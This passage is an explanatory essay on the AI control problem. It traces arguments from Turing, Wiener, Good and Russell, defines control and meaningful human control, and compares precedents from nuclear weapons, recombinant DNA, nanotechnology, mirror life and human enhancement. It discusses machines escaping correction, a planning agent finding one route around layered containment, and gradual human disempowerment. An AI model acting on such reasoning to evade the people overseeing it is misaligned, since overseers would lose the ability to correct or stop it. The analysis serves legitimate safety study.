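# If We Succeed: Keeping Control of Engineered Entities More Capable Than Their Makers

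## The question of success and the meaning of control

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is how people could remain able to direct, correct and stop machines more capable than themselves. It mainly concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, but the field has aimed to build machines with general ability since its beginnings, and mathematicians and computer scientists have argued about the consequences since about 1950.

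Safety engineering mostly studies failure. Engineers ask what happens if a reactor loses its cooling or a laboratory strain escapes, and they consider a plant safe if it runs as designed. With AI, the intended outcome is itself a challenge, because a machine that plans and acts better than people may be difficult to correct precisely when it works. Stuart Russell (2022), a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, remarks in *If We Succeed* that the question "What if we succeed?" seldom appears in the AI literature, which concentrates on the pursuit of success.

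### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, answered the question in a lecture in Manchester in 1951. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) reproduces another of his remarks from that year. In it, Turing left open whether people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but wrote that even if they could, the species would feel greatly humbled.

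The mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), examined in more detail how people might lose control of machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) first argued that a machine's speed could let it escape human control even if it were no cleverer than people, because they might understand what it did only long after it had finished. The checkers programs of the day could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of learning, and Wiener took this to mean that their maker already no longer had fully effective control of them.

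Machines also pursue exactly what people tell them to pursue. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In a grimmer case, a machine learns to fight from war games. If the scoring of the games doesn't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. He therefore warns that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they want. People can live with a wrong purpose in a machine they can stop in time, but getting the purpose right matters more as their chance to interfere shrinks.

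Wiener doubted that intelligence and obedience could grow together. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both clever and subservient, but he held that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supported this with a guess that Greek philosopher slaves managed their less intelligent Roman owners. The analogy is weak because a slave has his own interests before any master buys him, whereas designers choose at least part of what a machine pursues, though how large a part is still unsettled.

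The statistician Irving John Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, added the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces this idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is circular because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would already need enough control, or enough luck, to get an honest and correct answer.

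Good's essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In an earlier piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he wanted a single machine "under the control of the United Nations", because several machines might come into conflict. He guessed that it would arrive in 1978, but did not explain how the United Nations would control it.

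### Russell's argument from power

Russell turns Turing's remark into an argument. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Human power over the world and over other species comes from human intelligence.
2. People will build systems with more intelligence than humans have.
3. Those systems will therefore be more powerful than humans.
4. So people face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.

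Russell uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. The danger comes from objectives that people specify incompletely or wrongly, and that a competent machine then pursues despite any interference. The argument does not require the machine to become conscious or acquire a will of its own.

Russell has since answered his own question. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) asks how people could retain power forever over more powerful systems and replies, "Obviously, we can't." He then asks instead what mathematical problem people could set a machine and be happy with the result, however well the machine solved it. He proposes the assistance game, a model in which a machine must serve a person's preferences without knowing for certain what they are.

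Critics have attacked nearly every step. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, deny that intelligence amounts to power. They argue that ability on a test becomes influence only through things such as tools, money, permission to act and the cooperation of people or other systems. A mediocre system in a critical role may matter more than a brilliant one that only produces text. This is right about a model that nobody connects to anything, but it has less force against a model in commercial use, because the owners supply tools and permissions so that the model can do its work.

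Russell concedes that "more intelligent" is also an imprecise comparison. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program is excellent at planning but has no memory, so there will be no single moment at which AI passes human intelligence. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because machines would only have to outdo people in the abilities that decide a contest over resources and decisions, not necessarily in every ability people have.

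The next claim is a forecast that people will build such systems. Russell wrote in 2022 that general-purpose AI was not close and still needed conceptual breakthroughs. In the 2024 talk he thought that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, might be a detour. His co-author Peter Norvig held that the basic template already existed, as the Wright brothers' machine was the template for the aeroplane, and events since then have supported Norvig's view.

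The conclusion depends heavily on the word "forever". As an illustration, if people have a constant probability p of irrecoverably losing control each year, the chance that they still have it after T years is (1 − p)^T. With p at one in a thousand, that chance is about 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years. Any constant yearly risk, however small, means that people will almost certainly lose control eventually. Keeping control for good therefore requires the yearly risk to fall fast enough that the total over all years stays small.

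Other writers reject the aim itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. One holds that people never had control and so cannot lose it. The other, the philosopher Sven Nyholm, points out that control over oneself is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not.

### The size of the prize

Why pursue something with this prospect attached? Russell offers some arithmetic. Suppose general-purpose AI let everyone on Earth live as well as a person at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion a year. An extra income that continues indefinitely is worth its yearly amount divided by the discount rate, the rate at which future money loses value compared with money today. At 5% this gives

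($750 trillion − $76 trillion) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion,

or $13.5 quadrillion. If the gain arrives gradually over ten years, Russell's figure drops to $9.4 quadrillion, and over twenty years to $6.8 quadrillion.

The calculation assumes no new inventions. The machines would apply existing technology more widely and with less human labour, repeating the tenfold rise in output per head that took place between 1820 and 2010. The result halves at a discount rate of 10%, and it leaves out the cost of building everything. Russell also warns that companies or countries may hoard the gains, and that land and other finite resources would become relatively more expensive. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the true value would still far exceed current spending. In his 2024 talk, he estimated the value at around $15 quadrillion, which makes a trillion-dollar data centre a small expense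 by comparison, and described it as a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer.

The sum depends on the unstated assumption that the machines will keep doing what people want. Good was franker about this in 1965. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but noted that "the sign is uncertain".

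### What control consists of

Control, as it matters for Russell's question, is people's lasting ability to set what an AI does, to correct it and to stop it. Suppose a company runs a national power grid and leaves the dispatching to an AI, which decides from minute to minute which power stations run and, in a shortage, whose supply to cut. A board of directors supervises it.

The board has legal authority if the company's licence entitles it to overrule or suspend the AI, but it may lack the practical ability to do so. Suppose the company dismissed its human dispatchers five years ago. The board may still order a shutdown, and the switch may still work, but nobody can then run the grid, so the order means a blackout. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general case, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority and physical access but finds intervention increasingly hard because it has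 no workable alternative. A board can also lose understanding while keeping both legal authority and practical ability. The right to intervene and a full staff of dispatchers are no use to a board that cannot tell a clever rerouting of current from the start of a collapse. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the brain receives no signals about the body's position.

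Oversight and alignment are easy to confuse with control. Oversight means watching and judging what an AI does, which the board does through audits, alarms and monthly reports. It is part of control, but it achieves nothing unless the overseer has the power to act on what they see. Alignment is the match between what an AI tries to do and what people want or would endorse. A well-aligned dispatcher could serve the country for decades under a board that had no means of stopping it, but that board would be relying on the dispatcher to stay aligned and would have no remedy if it didn't. A poorly aligned dispatcher might do little damage if its board stopped it promptly.

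According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an overseer needs not only authority but also usable information, time to assess it, and a means of changing the outcome. Without these three, approval becomes largely formal. They describe intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide and act. As a rough test for the grid, these four stages together must take less time than the damage takes to become irreversible. If a fault spreads across the country in ten minutes and the engineers need an hour to work out what the AI is doing, even a good switch does not give the board control of that event.

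The board can address this without watching every decision. It can forbid the AI to cut off more than a set number of households without human consent, or install breakers that trip before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Automatic limits like these skip the slow stages of the sequence. But people must set them in advance, for dangers they have already thought of, and this gets harder as the AI becomes able to do more things its supervisors haven't imagined.

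### Meaningful human control

Armed forces faced the gap between formal and real control before most other users of AI. In debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, the usual reassurance was that a human would remain "in the loop". Critics found this too weak, and the campaign group Article 36 proposed that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". Under this principle, humans, not computers, should control decisions about lethal force and bear moral responsibility for them. Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase before anyone had worked out what it required.

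Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to fill it in. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, they note, but has neither the information nor the options to affect what happens. They borrow from a theory of moral responsibility which holds people responsible for an action when they could respond to reasons for and against it, and when the decision was truly their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions:

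- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

Suppose a heatwave leaves the grid short of power, and the AI must cut off either a smelter or a district with a hospital. The AI meets the tracking condition if the presence of the hospital and the weight people give to patients' lives change its choice. The tracing condition holds if, for example, the head of operations had the training to foresee how the AI would behave in a heatwave and the means to change that behaviour. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a company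 cannot meet the tracing condition by naming someone to blame.

Kozlovski regards tracking as a form of the alignment problem and objects that reasons do not always single out one action. If a system must choose between two similar towns, and there are good reasons to spare either, even a system that responds perfectly to human reasons has to make a choice those reasons do not determine. One such choice is trivial, but the thousands a dispatcher makes each year amount to a policy.

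The account also permits a great deal of machine autonomy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that more autonomous systems can and should remain under human control, since control in their sense depends on how a system responds to reasons and who answers for it, and does not require constant human operation. This suits a self-driving car better than a superintelligence, because tracing requires a human who understands what the system can do, and fewer people will understand that as the system improves. The concept also remains unsettled in practice. A review of its use in medicine, *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, counts tracing in 17 records and tracking in 12, and finds no consistent picture of which conditions are essential.

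### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues argue that people who write about losing control to AI rarely say what control is. They say these writers usually mean control of the AI itself, while people care about things such as food, friendship and working courts. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook still fails to achieve the goal of eating.

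On their account, whoever is in control needs four things. The grid company must be able to set its goals and change them, for instance when the country decides to close its coal plants. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide and strong enough to counter disturbances from the weather and the market. And its parts must work toward compatible goals, so that a maintenance department trying to save money does not undo the dispatchers' work.

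Control therefore comes in degrees and belongs to someone in particular. The board may lose control of individual dispatch decisions and still decide what the grid is for. The company may be firmly in control while its customers are not. People can also lose control without a machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts so swamped with AI-generated fake evidence that judges can no longer do their work. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose some control. The definition also allows for gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them, without any revolt by machines.

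This definition is so broad that the grid company would count as losing control, because of insufficient variety, if a drought emptied the reservoirs, and an ordinary bankruptcy would count as a loss of control too. Russell worries about a narrower and worse kind of loss, which people cannot reverse because a more capable agent prevents them. Both ideas involve the ability to reset goals. People who deliberately handed final authority to a trusted AI might get everything they had asked for, but on this definition they would remain in control only as long as they could change their minds and have the change take effect.

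### AI in December 2026

No superintelligence in the sense defined above existed in December 2026, but AI had passed human experts in some demanding kinds of work. Programs had beaten the world champions at chess and Go by 2017, as Russell recounts, but each could play only one game. The systems of 2026 can do a far wider range of tasks, and many work as agents that plan a task, use software tools and carry out long sequences of steps with less human oversight than before. Sienicki and Sienicki, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that agents still had reliability problems on complex tasks that year, and that tests before release can overstate a model's practical performance or miss important behaviour. Mistakes by such agents can have widespread effects. Chin and colleagues mention agents that inadvertently shut down Amazon's cloud service while working on its code,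 disrupting communications around the world.

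## What makers of earlier technologies asked about success

Russell's question has precedents. Scientists and engineers asked what would follow from success with nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, self-replicating nanomachines and mirror-image organisms, often while they were still working on them. Lawyers and philosophers asked it about genetically enhanced humans. These five cases are the nearest thing to historical evidence on it, although none posed quite the same problem as a superintelligence would.

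### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

For the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, success meant a bomb that exploded. Early on, some of its physicists asked whether the explosion might also ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would heat the surrounding air to extreme temperatures, and nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can react and release energy. If these reactions released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

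In 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosions, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up their analysis of whether such an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. For each temperature, they calculated how fast nuclear reactions would heat the air and how fast its electrons would radiate that heat away. Their safety factor was the ratio of losses to gains. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor was lowest, at about 1.6, above a hundred billion degrees, a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce in enough air to matter. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces their conclusion that "no self-propagating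 chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

The word "likely" has bothered people since. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the physics convincing but points out that the three men gave no probability of catastrophe and no way to derive one. They conceded that the fire might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and they wanted further work. But Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. When Kent asked about this in 2000, the physicist Hans Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had invented the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

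Whatever its origin, the figure suggests how much risk Compton would have accepted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an expected loss of some 7,000 lives, without counting anyone born later. Kent found physicists no more careful half a century later, when they assessed whether a collider at Brookhaven might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group calculated that, on some assumptions, the risk was at most about one in ten thousand, and said that this left "a comfortable margin of error", a remark they withdrew after Kent objected. Kent estimates that existing radiation standards would require a yearly risk below about one in 10^15. He wants society to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone proposes an experiment, and wants people with no stake in it to join the debate.

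The first test, in July 1945, did not set fire to the air. That is weaker evidence for the calculation than it seems, since nobody would have survived to record the opposite result. A better check came in 1979, when two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that a runaway reaction in the ocean would need twenty times the actual concentration of deuterium and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

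The makers asked early and got a good answer. But their question was about an accident, and they could answer it because they understood the relevant forces well enough to put a limit on what they didn't know.

### A world in which the bomb works

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), scientists at the Chicago laboratory formed a committee under the physicist James Franck soon after Compton brought them this news. The committee finished its work in ten days. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) assumed that the bomb would work and asked what kind of world would follow.

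The scientists considered how the United States might stay safe on its own. Secrecy would last a few years at most, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. The country could not monopolise uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and surely had some. America could build more and better bombs than anyone else, but that would not protect it from a surprise attack and might tempt a frightened rival to strike first. The only remaining defence was to scatter the population. A country with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy some 500 square miles, so Americans would have to spread out until no area of that size was worth attacking. The scientists knew this was unrealistic, but included it to show what life without an international agreement would require.

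Franck's group opposed surprise use on Japan whether or not nations could agree to control the bomb. A country that had secretly built the bomb and suddenly dropped it would find it hard to win the trust an agreement needs, and if no agreement was possible, early use would only start the arms race sooner. The group proposed a demonstration on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. An edited version of their report, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), adds the counterarguments that the public might not pay for further work on a weapon it had never seen, and that other countries might already know enough for the delay to increase mistrust.

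The report's forecasts were mostly accurate. It predicted that the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report also warned of a crippling surprise attack on American cities, which has not happened in the eight decades since.

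Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision on 21 June. He and his colleagues had foreseen the consequences of success better than almost anyone, yet they had no authority over what happened next.

### The plans of 1946

A few months after the Second World War, the American government asked five consultants, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after the heads of the two groups behind it. The consultants concluded unanimously that the obvious plan, banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check, would not work.

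Inspectors would have to judge intentions, because a power programme and a bomb programme look alike for most of their course. A single uranium separation plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters, and able scientists would not want such dreary work. The inspections would imply bad faith every day, and a nation that suspected its neighbour would have a reason to start secret work itself. The consultants also argued that nobody can look intelligently for a factory that runs on a principle they have never heard of, so the controlling agency would have to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it.

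The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes. It would own the dangerous facilities and materials outright and develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, while nations would keep only the safe activities. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not have to determine its purpose, because its existence would break the rules. The consultants wanted such danger signals to be unambiguous and to come early enough for other countries to act. They also wanted each nation to be left reasonably secure if the arrangement collapsed.

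All this depended on the physical fact that atomic energy required uranium. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. But by the 1950s, prospectors had found so much more uranium that controlling the mines was no longer workable, as Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, took the plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and altered it. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start to destroy its bombs only once the system was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on all nuclear weapons first and enforcement afterwards, so each side wanted the other to take the risk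 first. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council was enough to keep it from taking effect.

Historians still disagree over whether a gentler plan could have succeeded. Oppenheimer thought Baruch had brought a bargaining position rather than a basis for agreement, and Summerscales writes that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the original report. The Soviet archives suggest that a gentler plan would have failed too, although Stalin did not reject inspection as such. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he approved a call for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. But he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, months before any plan was proposed, and Gromyko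 said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Nobody can know whether a better offer would have worked, but this evidence suggests that the veto clause was the immediate trigger of the failure rather than its underlying cause.

A smaller version of the plan survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. The arms race between the two superpowers eventually produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons. Summerscales adds that some countries, including India and Pakistan, first received help with peaceful nuclear programmes and later turned those programmes to weapons. The consultants of 1946 had feared this because peaceful and military nuclear work look alike.

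### Recombinant DNA and the weakened host

Biologists in the early 1970s had the less frightening goal of cutting DNA from one organism, joining it to DNA from another and growing the result in bacteria. If they succeeded, they could copy almost any gene in a flask. Success might also lead to someone swallowing a common gut bacterium that carried a gene from a tumour virus.

Biologists working on recombinant DNA raised concerns about its hazards themselves. In the summer of 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured at a summer school in Erice, Sicily, about joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* includes Berg's recollection that about eighty people stayed up until midnight after the lecture, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter calling for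 a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance to drugs that their species could not already withstand. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered gene cloning, also signed the letter.

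About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, turned their report into guidelines in June 1976 (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. At the lowest level, people worked at an open bench and washed their hands. The highest level required a sealed building or wing with air locks and filtered exhaust, and people had to shower on the way out.

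Physical containment fails when people are careless, so the biologists added a barrier inside the organism. In the conference's *Summary Statement*, Berg calls biological barriers the most significant contribution to limiting the spread of the new DNA. The host bacterium should be unable to survive in nature, and the vector, the plasmid or virus that carries the foreign DNA, should be unable to move into other hosts. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent much of 1975 weakening a laboratory strain of *E. coli* until it needed two chemicals it would rarely encounter outside a flask and died when exposed to bile.

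For the stronger class of host and vector, *Appendix I* of a later edition of the guidelines limits the escape of recombinant DNA, by survival or by transfer to another organism, to a rate below 1 in 10^8 under specified conditions. A litre of dense culture holds roughly 10^12 bacteria. If somebody spilled the whole litre, the permitted rate would still leave up to 10,000 survivors, so the weakened host was meant to be used with other barriers. If a safety cabinet lets out one cell in a thousand and the two barriers fail independently, the chance of escape for any one cell is 10^-3 × 10^-8, or 10^-11, and the expected number of escapes from the litre drops to ten.

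*Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records the biologist Robert Sinsheimer's objection that vectors would escape sooner or later and that nobody could then recall them. Unlike the pesticide DDT, which people could stop making, an organism reproduces on its own. The ethicist Daniel Callahan added that scientists had no moral duty to do the research but had a duty to do no harm, so uncertainty should count in favour of caution.

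Events have so far favoured Berg on the risk of an accident. No known epidemic has come from a recombinant organism made under the guidelines, though it is hard to say how much containment helped, because most of the organisms may have been harmless anyway. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and by 1982 patients were injecting human insulin made by bacteria. The larger gap was deliberate misuse. Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and in the same decade the Soviet Union was building a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to germ weapons. Crippled hosts are a good defence against laboratory accidents, but a state that wants a hardy germ can use a different host.

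### Replicators that turned out to be unnecessary

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, asked about success decades before there was anything to contain. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Success would make nearly anything very cheap to manufacture, but it would also bring exponential growth. If each replicator copied itself in a thousand seconds, one would become about 69 billion (2^36) in ten hours. With enough raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler warned that a tough, omnivorous replicator could spread too fast for anyone to stop and reduce the living world to dust. This idea became famous as "grey goo".

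Drexler's remedies resembled Asilomar's. He suggested assemblers with built-in limits on copying, and sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anything broke the seal. The chemist Richard Smalley doubted the premise, arguing that no mechanical fingers could place atoms one at a time in the way Drexler seemed to need. Robert Freitas, who took the danger seriously, calculated in 2000 that replicators' waste heat would make them detectable, and that a swarm slow enough to escape prompt notice would need around twenty months to finish its work.

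In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could instead hold rows of fixed machines, each making one kind of part and passing it on. None could feed or copy itself outside the factory. They argued that a runaway replicator was unlikely to arise by accident, because it would be hard to design and useless to a manufacturer. They thought deliberate misuse, especially in new weapons, deserved more concern.

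Nobody has built either device, so neither view has been tested. The episode does show that asking early can tie the public argument to one imagined design, as Drexler's first warning did for eighteen years. It also shows that leaving out a dangerous property, when the product doesn't need it, is better than containing it. That option exists for AI only if people can get what they want from systems that don't plan and act in the world for themselves, and in 2026 developers were selling agents precisely because they plan and act for themselves.

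### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which several of them had hoped to make. Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The first author, Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell. Success would have given scientists a new way to study the origin of life and perhaps a way to manufacture drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

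Enzymes and immune receptors recognise molecules by shape, and many would fail to bind to mirror-image ones. This property made mirror molecules attractive, but it also worried the scientists. They feared that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems would barely respond, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack them. One counterargument is that a mirror bacterium would starve because the nutrients around it would have the wrong handedness. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness and that an engineer could equip the cell to use others.

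They also judged the Asilomar solution insufficient. A mirror bacterium could depend on a laboratory chemical, as Curtiss's strain did, but once the method existed, someone else could make a version without the dependence, by mistake or on purpose. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders should say in advance that they would not fund the work. Research on mirror molecules could continue.

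Conferences in Paris and Manchester discussed the proposal in 2025, and that year UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Since then, scientists have mostly argued about where research should stop. A natural stopping point is the mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins in quantity, because a self-sustaining mirror cell would need one. Chemists who want it for drug research object that stopping there would prevent useful work because of a danger that may never arise.

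Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of makers giving up their own goal. It was easy to give up because a mirror bacterium was, by their 2024 estimate, at least a decade away, no company depended on one, and no army was known to want one. They had no incentive comparable to the trillions in Russell's calculation. It is also too soon to call the decision a success, since nobody could yet have broken it.

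### Enhanced humans

Genetic engineering of people is the only other project whose products might surpass their makers in general ability. If Russell's argument from power applies to any entity more capable than ourselves, it should apply to genetically engineered people too.

The bioethicists and lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi came close to making that argument in 2002. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* they called for an international treaty, framed in terms of human rights, to ban reproductive cloning and heritable changes to the human genome. They predicted that an altered "posthuman" species would probably see ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary people might strike first out of fear, so they compared species-altering experiments to weapons of mass destruction. But they did not ask how ordinary people might supervise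 or correct the enhanced ones, as someone would ask about a machine.

Other critics focused less on power. Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), feared that enhancement would undermine the shared human nature on which he thought equal rights depend. Jürgen Habermas, whose worry was the opposite of Russell's, thought that parents who chose a child's genes would have too much control over someone who should be their equal.

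The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the fullest reply on moral status, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) and *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He treats moral status as a threshold. Any being that can give and respond to reasons counts as a person, and being cleverer does not make it more of one, just as a brilliant colleague has no stronger right to life than a dull one. On this view, enhancement would not lower the status of people who were not enhanced. Buchanan did concede that the enhanced might reorganise work and politics around their own abilities and shut other people out, much as modern economies exclude those who cannot read. He preferred to spread useful enhancements widely rather than ban them. His reply works better against Fukuyama than against Annas, because people with equal formal rights may still be at the mercy of a stronger group that ignores those rights.

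Hardly anyone spoke of controlling enhanced people, partly because they would be somebody's children. Planning for lasting control over them would mean planning for slavery, as Nyholm's objection implies. Control was also less urgent, because enhanced people would need some twenty years to grow up, would arrive a few at a time, and would learn language and manners from the unenhanced. Critics could assume that they would want recognisably human things. None of this applies to a machine that its makers can copy in an afternoon, except perhaps the moral objection, which would apply if the machine had interests of its own.

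Nobody adopted the treaty. A decade later the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 made heritable changes practical, and scientists went back to the method of the 1970s. *Trust in Science* describes the same steps in both cases, first informal talks, then a published call for a ban on certain uses, and finally a larger conference. Not everyone complied, and in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court later sent him to prison. He was trying to prevent an infection rather than produce superior people, so the harder question that Annas and Buchanan argued about remains untested.

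### Things that spread and things that plan

Makers sometimes ask about success early. The talk at Erice took place before anyone had cloned a gene, and the warning about mirror life came a decade or more before mirror life itself. Early questions changed what people did mainly where few laboratories were involved and they lost little by pausing. Franck's group wrote five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, during a war, and changed nothing. On that pattern, AI in 2026 looks more like the atomic bomb in 1945 than recombinant DNA in 1974, because rivals are already racing and have spent a great deal of money.

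Weakened bacteria, sealed laboratories and limits on copying were all designed on the assumption that the thing being contained multiplies blindly. Bacteria evolve, which threatens any barrier, but they do not study the barriers and plan a way out. The weakness of the host therefore has nothing to do with the leak in the cabinet, and the calculation for the spilled litre can legitimately multiply the two small probabilities. An agent that understood both barriers could look for a single way around them, such as a technician willing to carry it out. The failures would then no longer be independent, and the figure of 10^-11 would be meaningless.

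Only the consultants of 1946 designed controls for an opponent that plans, and their opponents were governments about as intelligent as the inspectors. Even so, the consultants held that controllers must know at least as much as those they control. People supervising a superintelligence could not, by definition, meet that condition. They would need a substitute, perhaps the consultants' other idea of making violations obvious even to someone who could not have devised them.

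Five cases are too few to support a general law, and these five are not a fair sample because they are famous for somebody having asked the question. A list of technologies whose makers never asked, such as leaded petrol or the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, would make foresight look worse. The sample also excludes any disaster that would have left nobody to record it. Three of the feared things, the omnivorous replicator, the mirror bacterium and the superior human, do not exist, so those forecasts have not yet been tested. None of the five cases required people to keep control of something that was already operating and more capable than they were.

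## Mathematical models of a machine that accepts correction

There is no historical case of people correcting something more capable than themselves, but mathematicians can model one. Their models are small, usually with one person, one machine and one switch. The machine is an agent in the economist's sense, meaning it picks whichever action has the highest expected value. The mathematicians then work out whether such an agent would let the person stop it.

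### The assistance game

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, designers specify an objective and the machine pursues it. In his alternative, the assistance game, a person and a machine are players with the same payoff, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The machine starts with a prior, a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and updates it as it observes what the person does, requests, forbids or leaves alone.

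Suppose a machine books flights for a woman who may care most about price or most about sleep. It can learn which from her past bookings. But she knows the machine is learning, so she may choose an expensive daytime flight once just to show that she cares more about sleep, and the machine can interpret that choice as meant to teach it. Because each considers how the other will reason, this is a problem in game theory as well as statistics.

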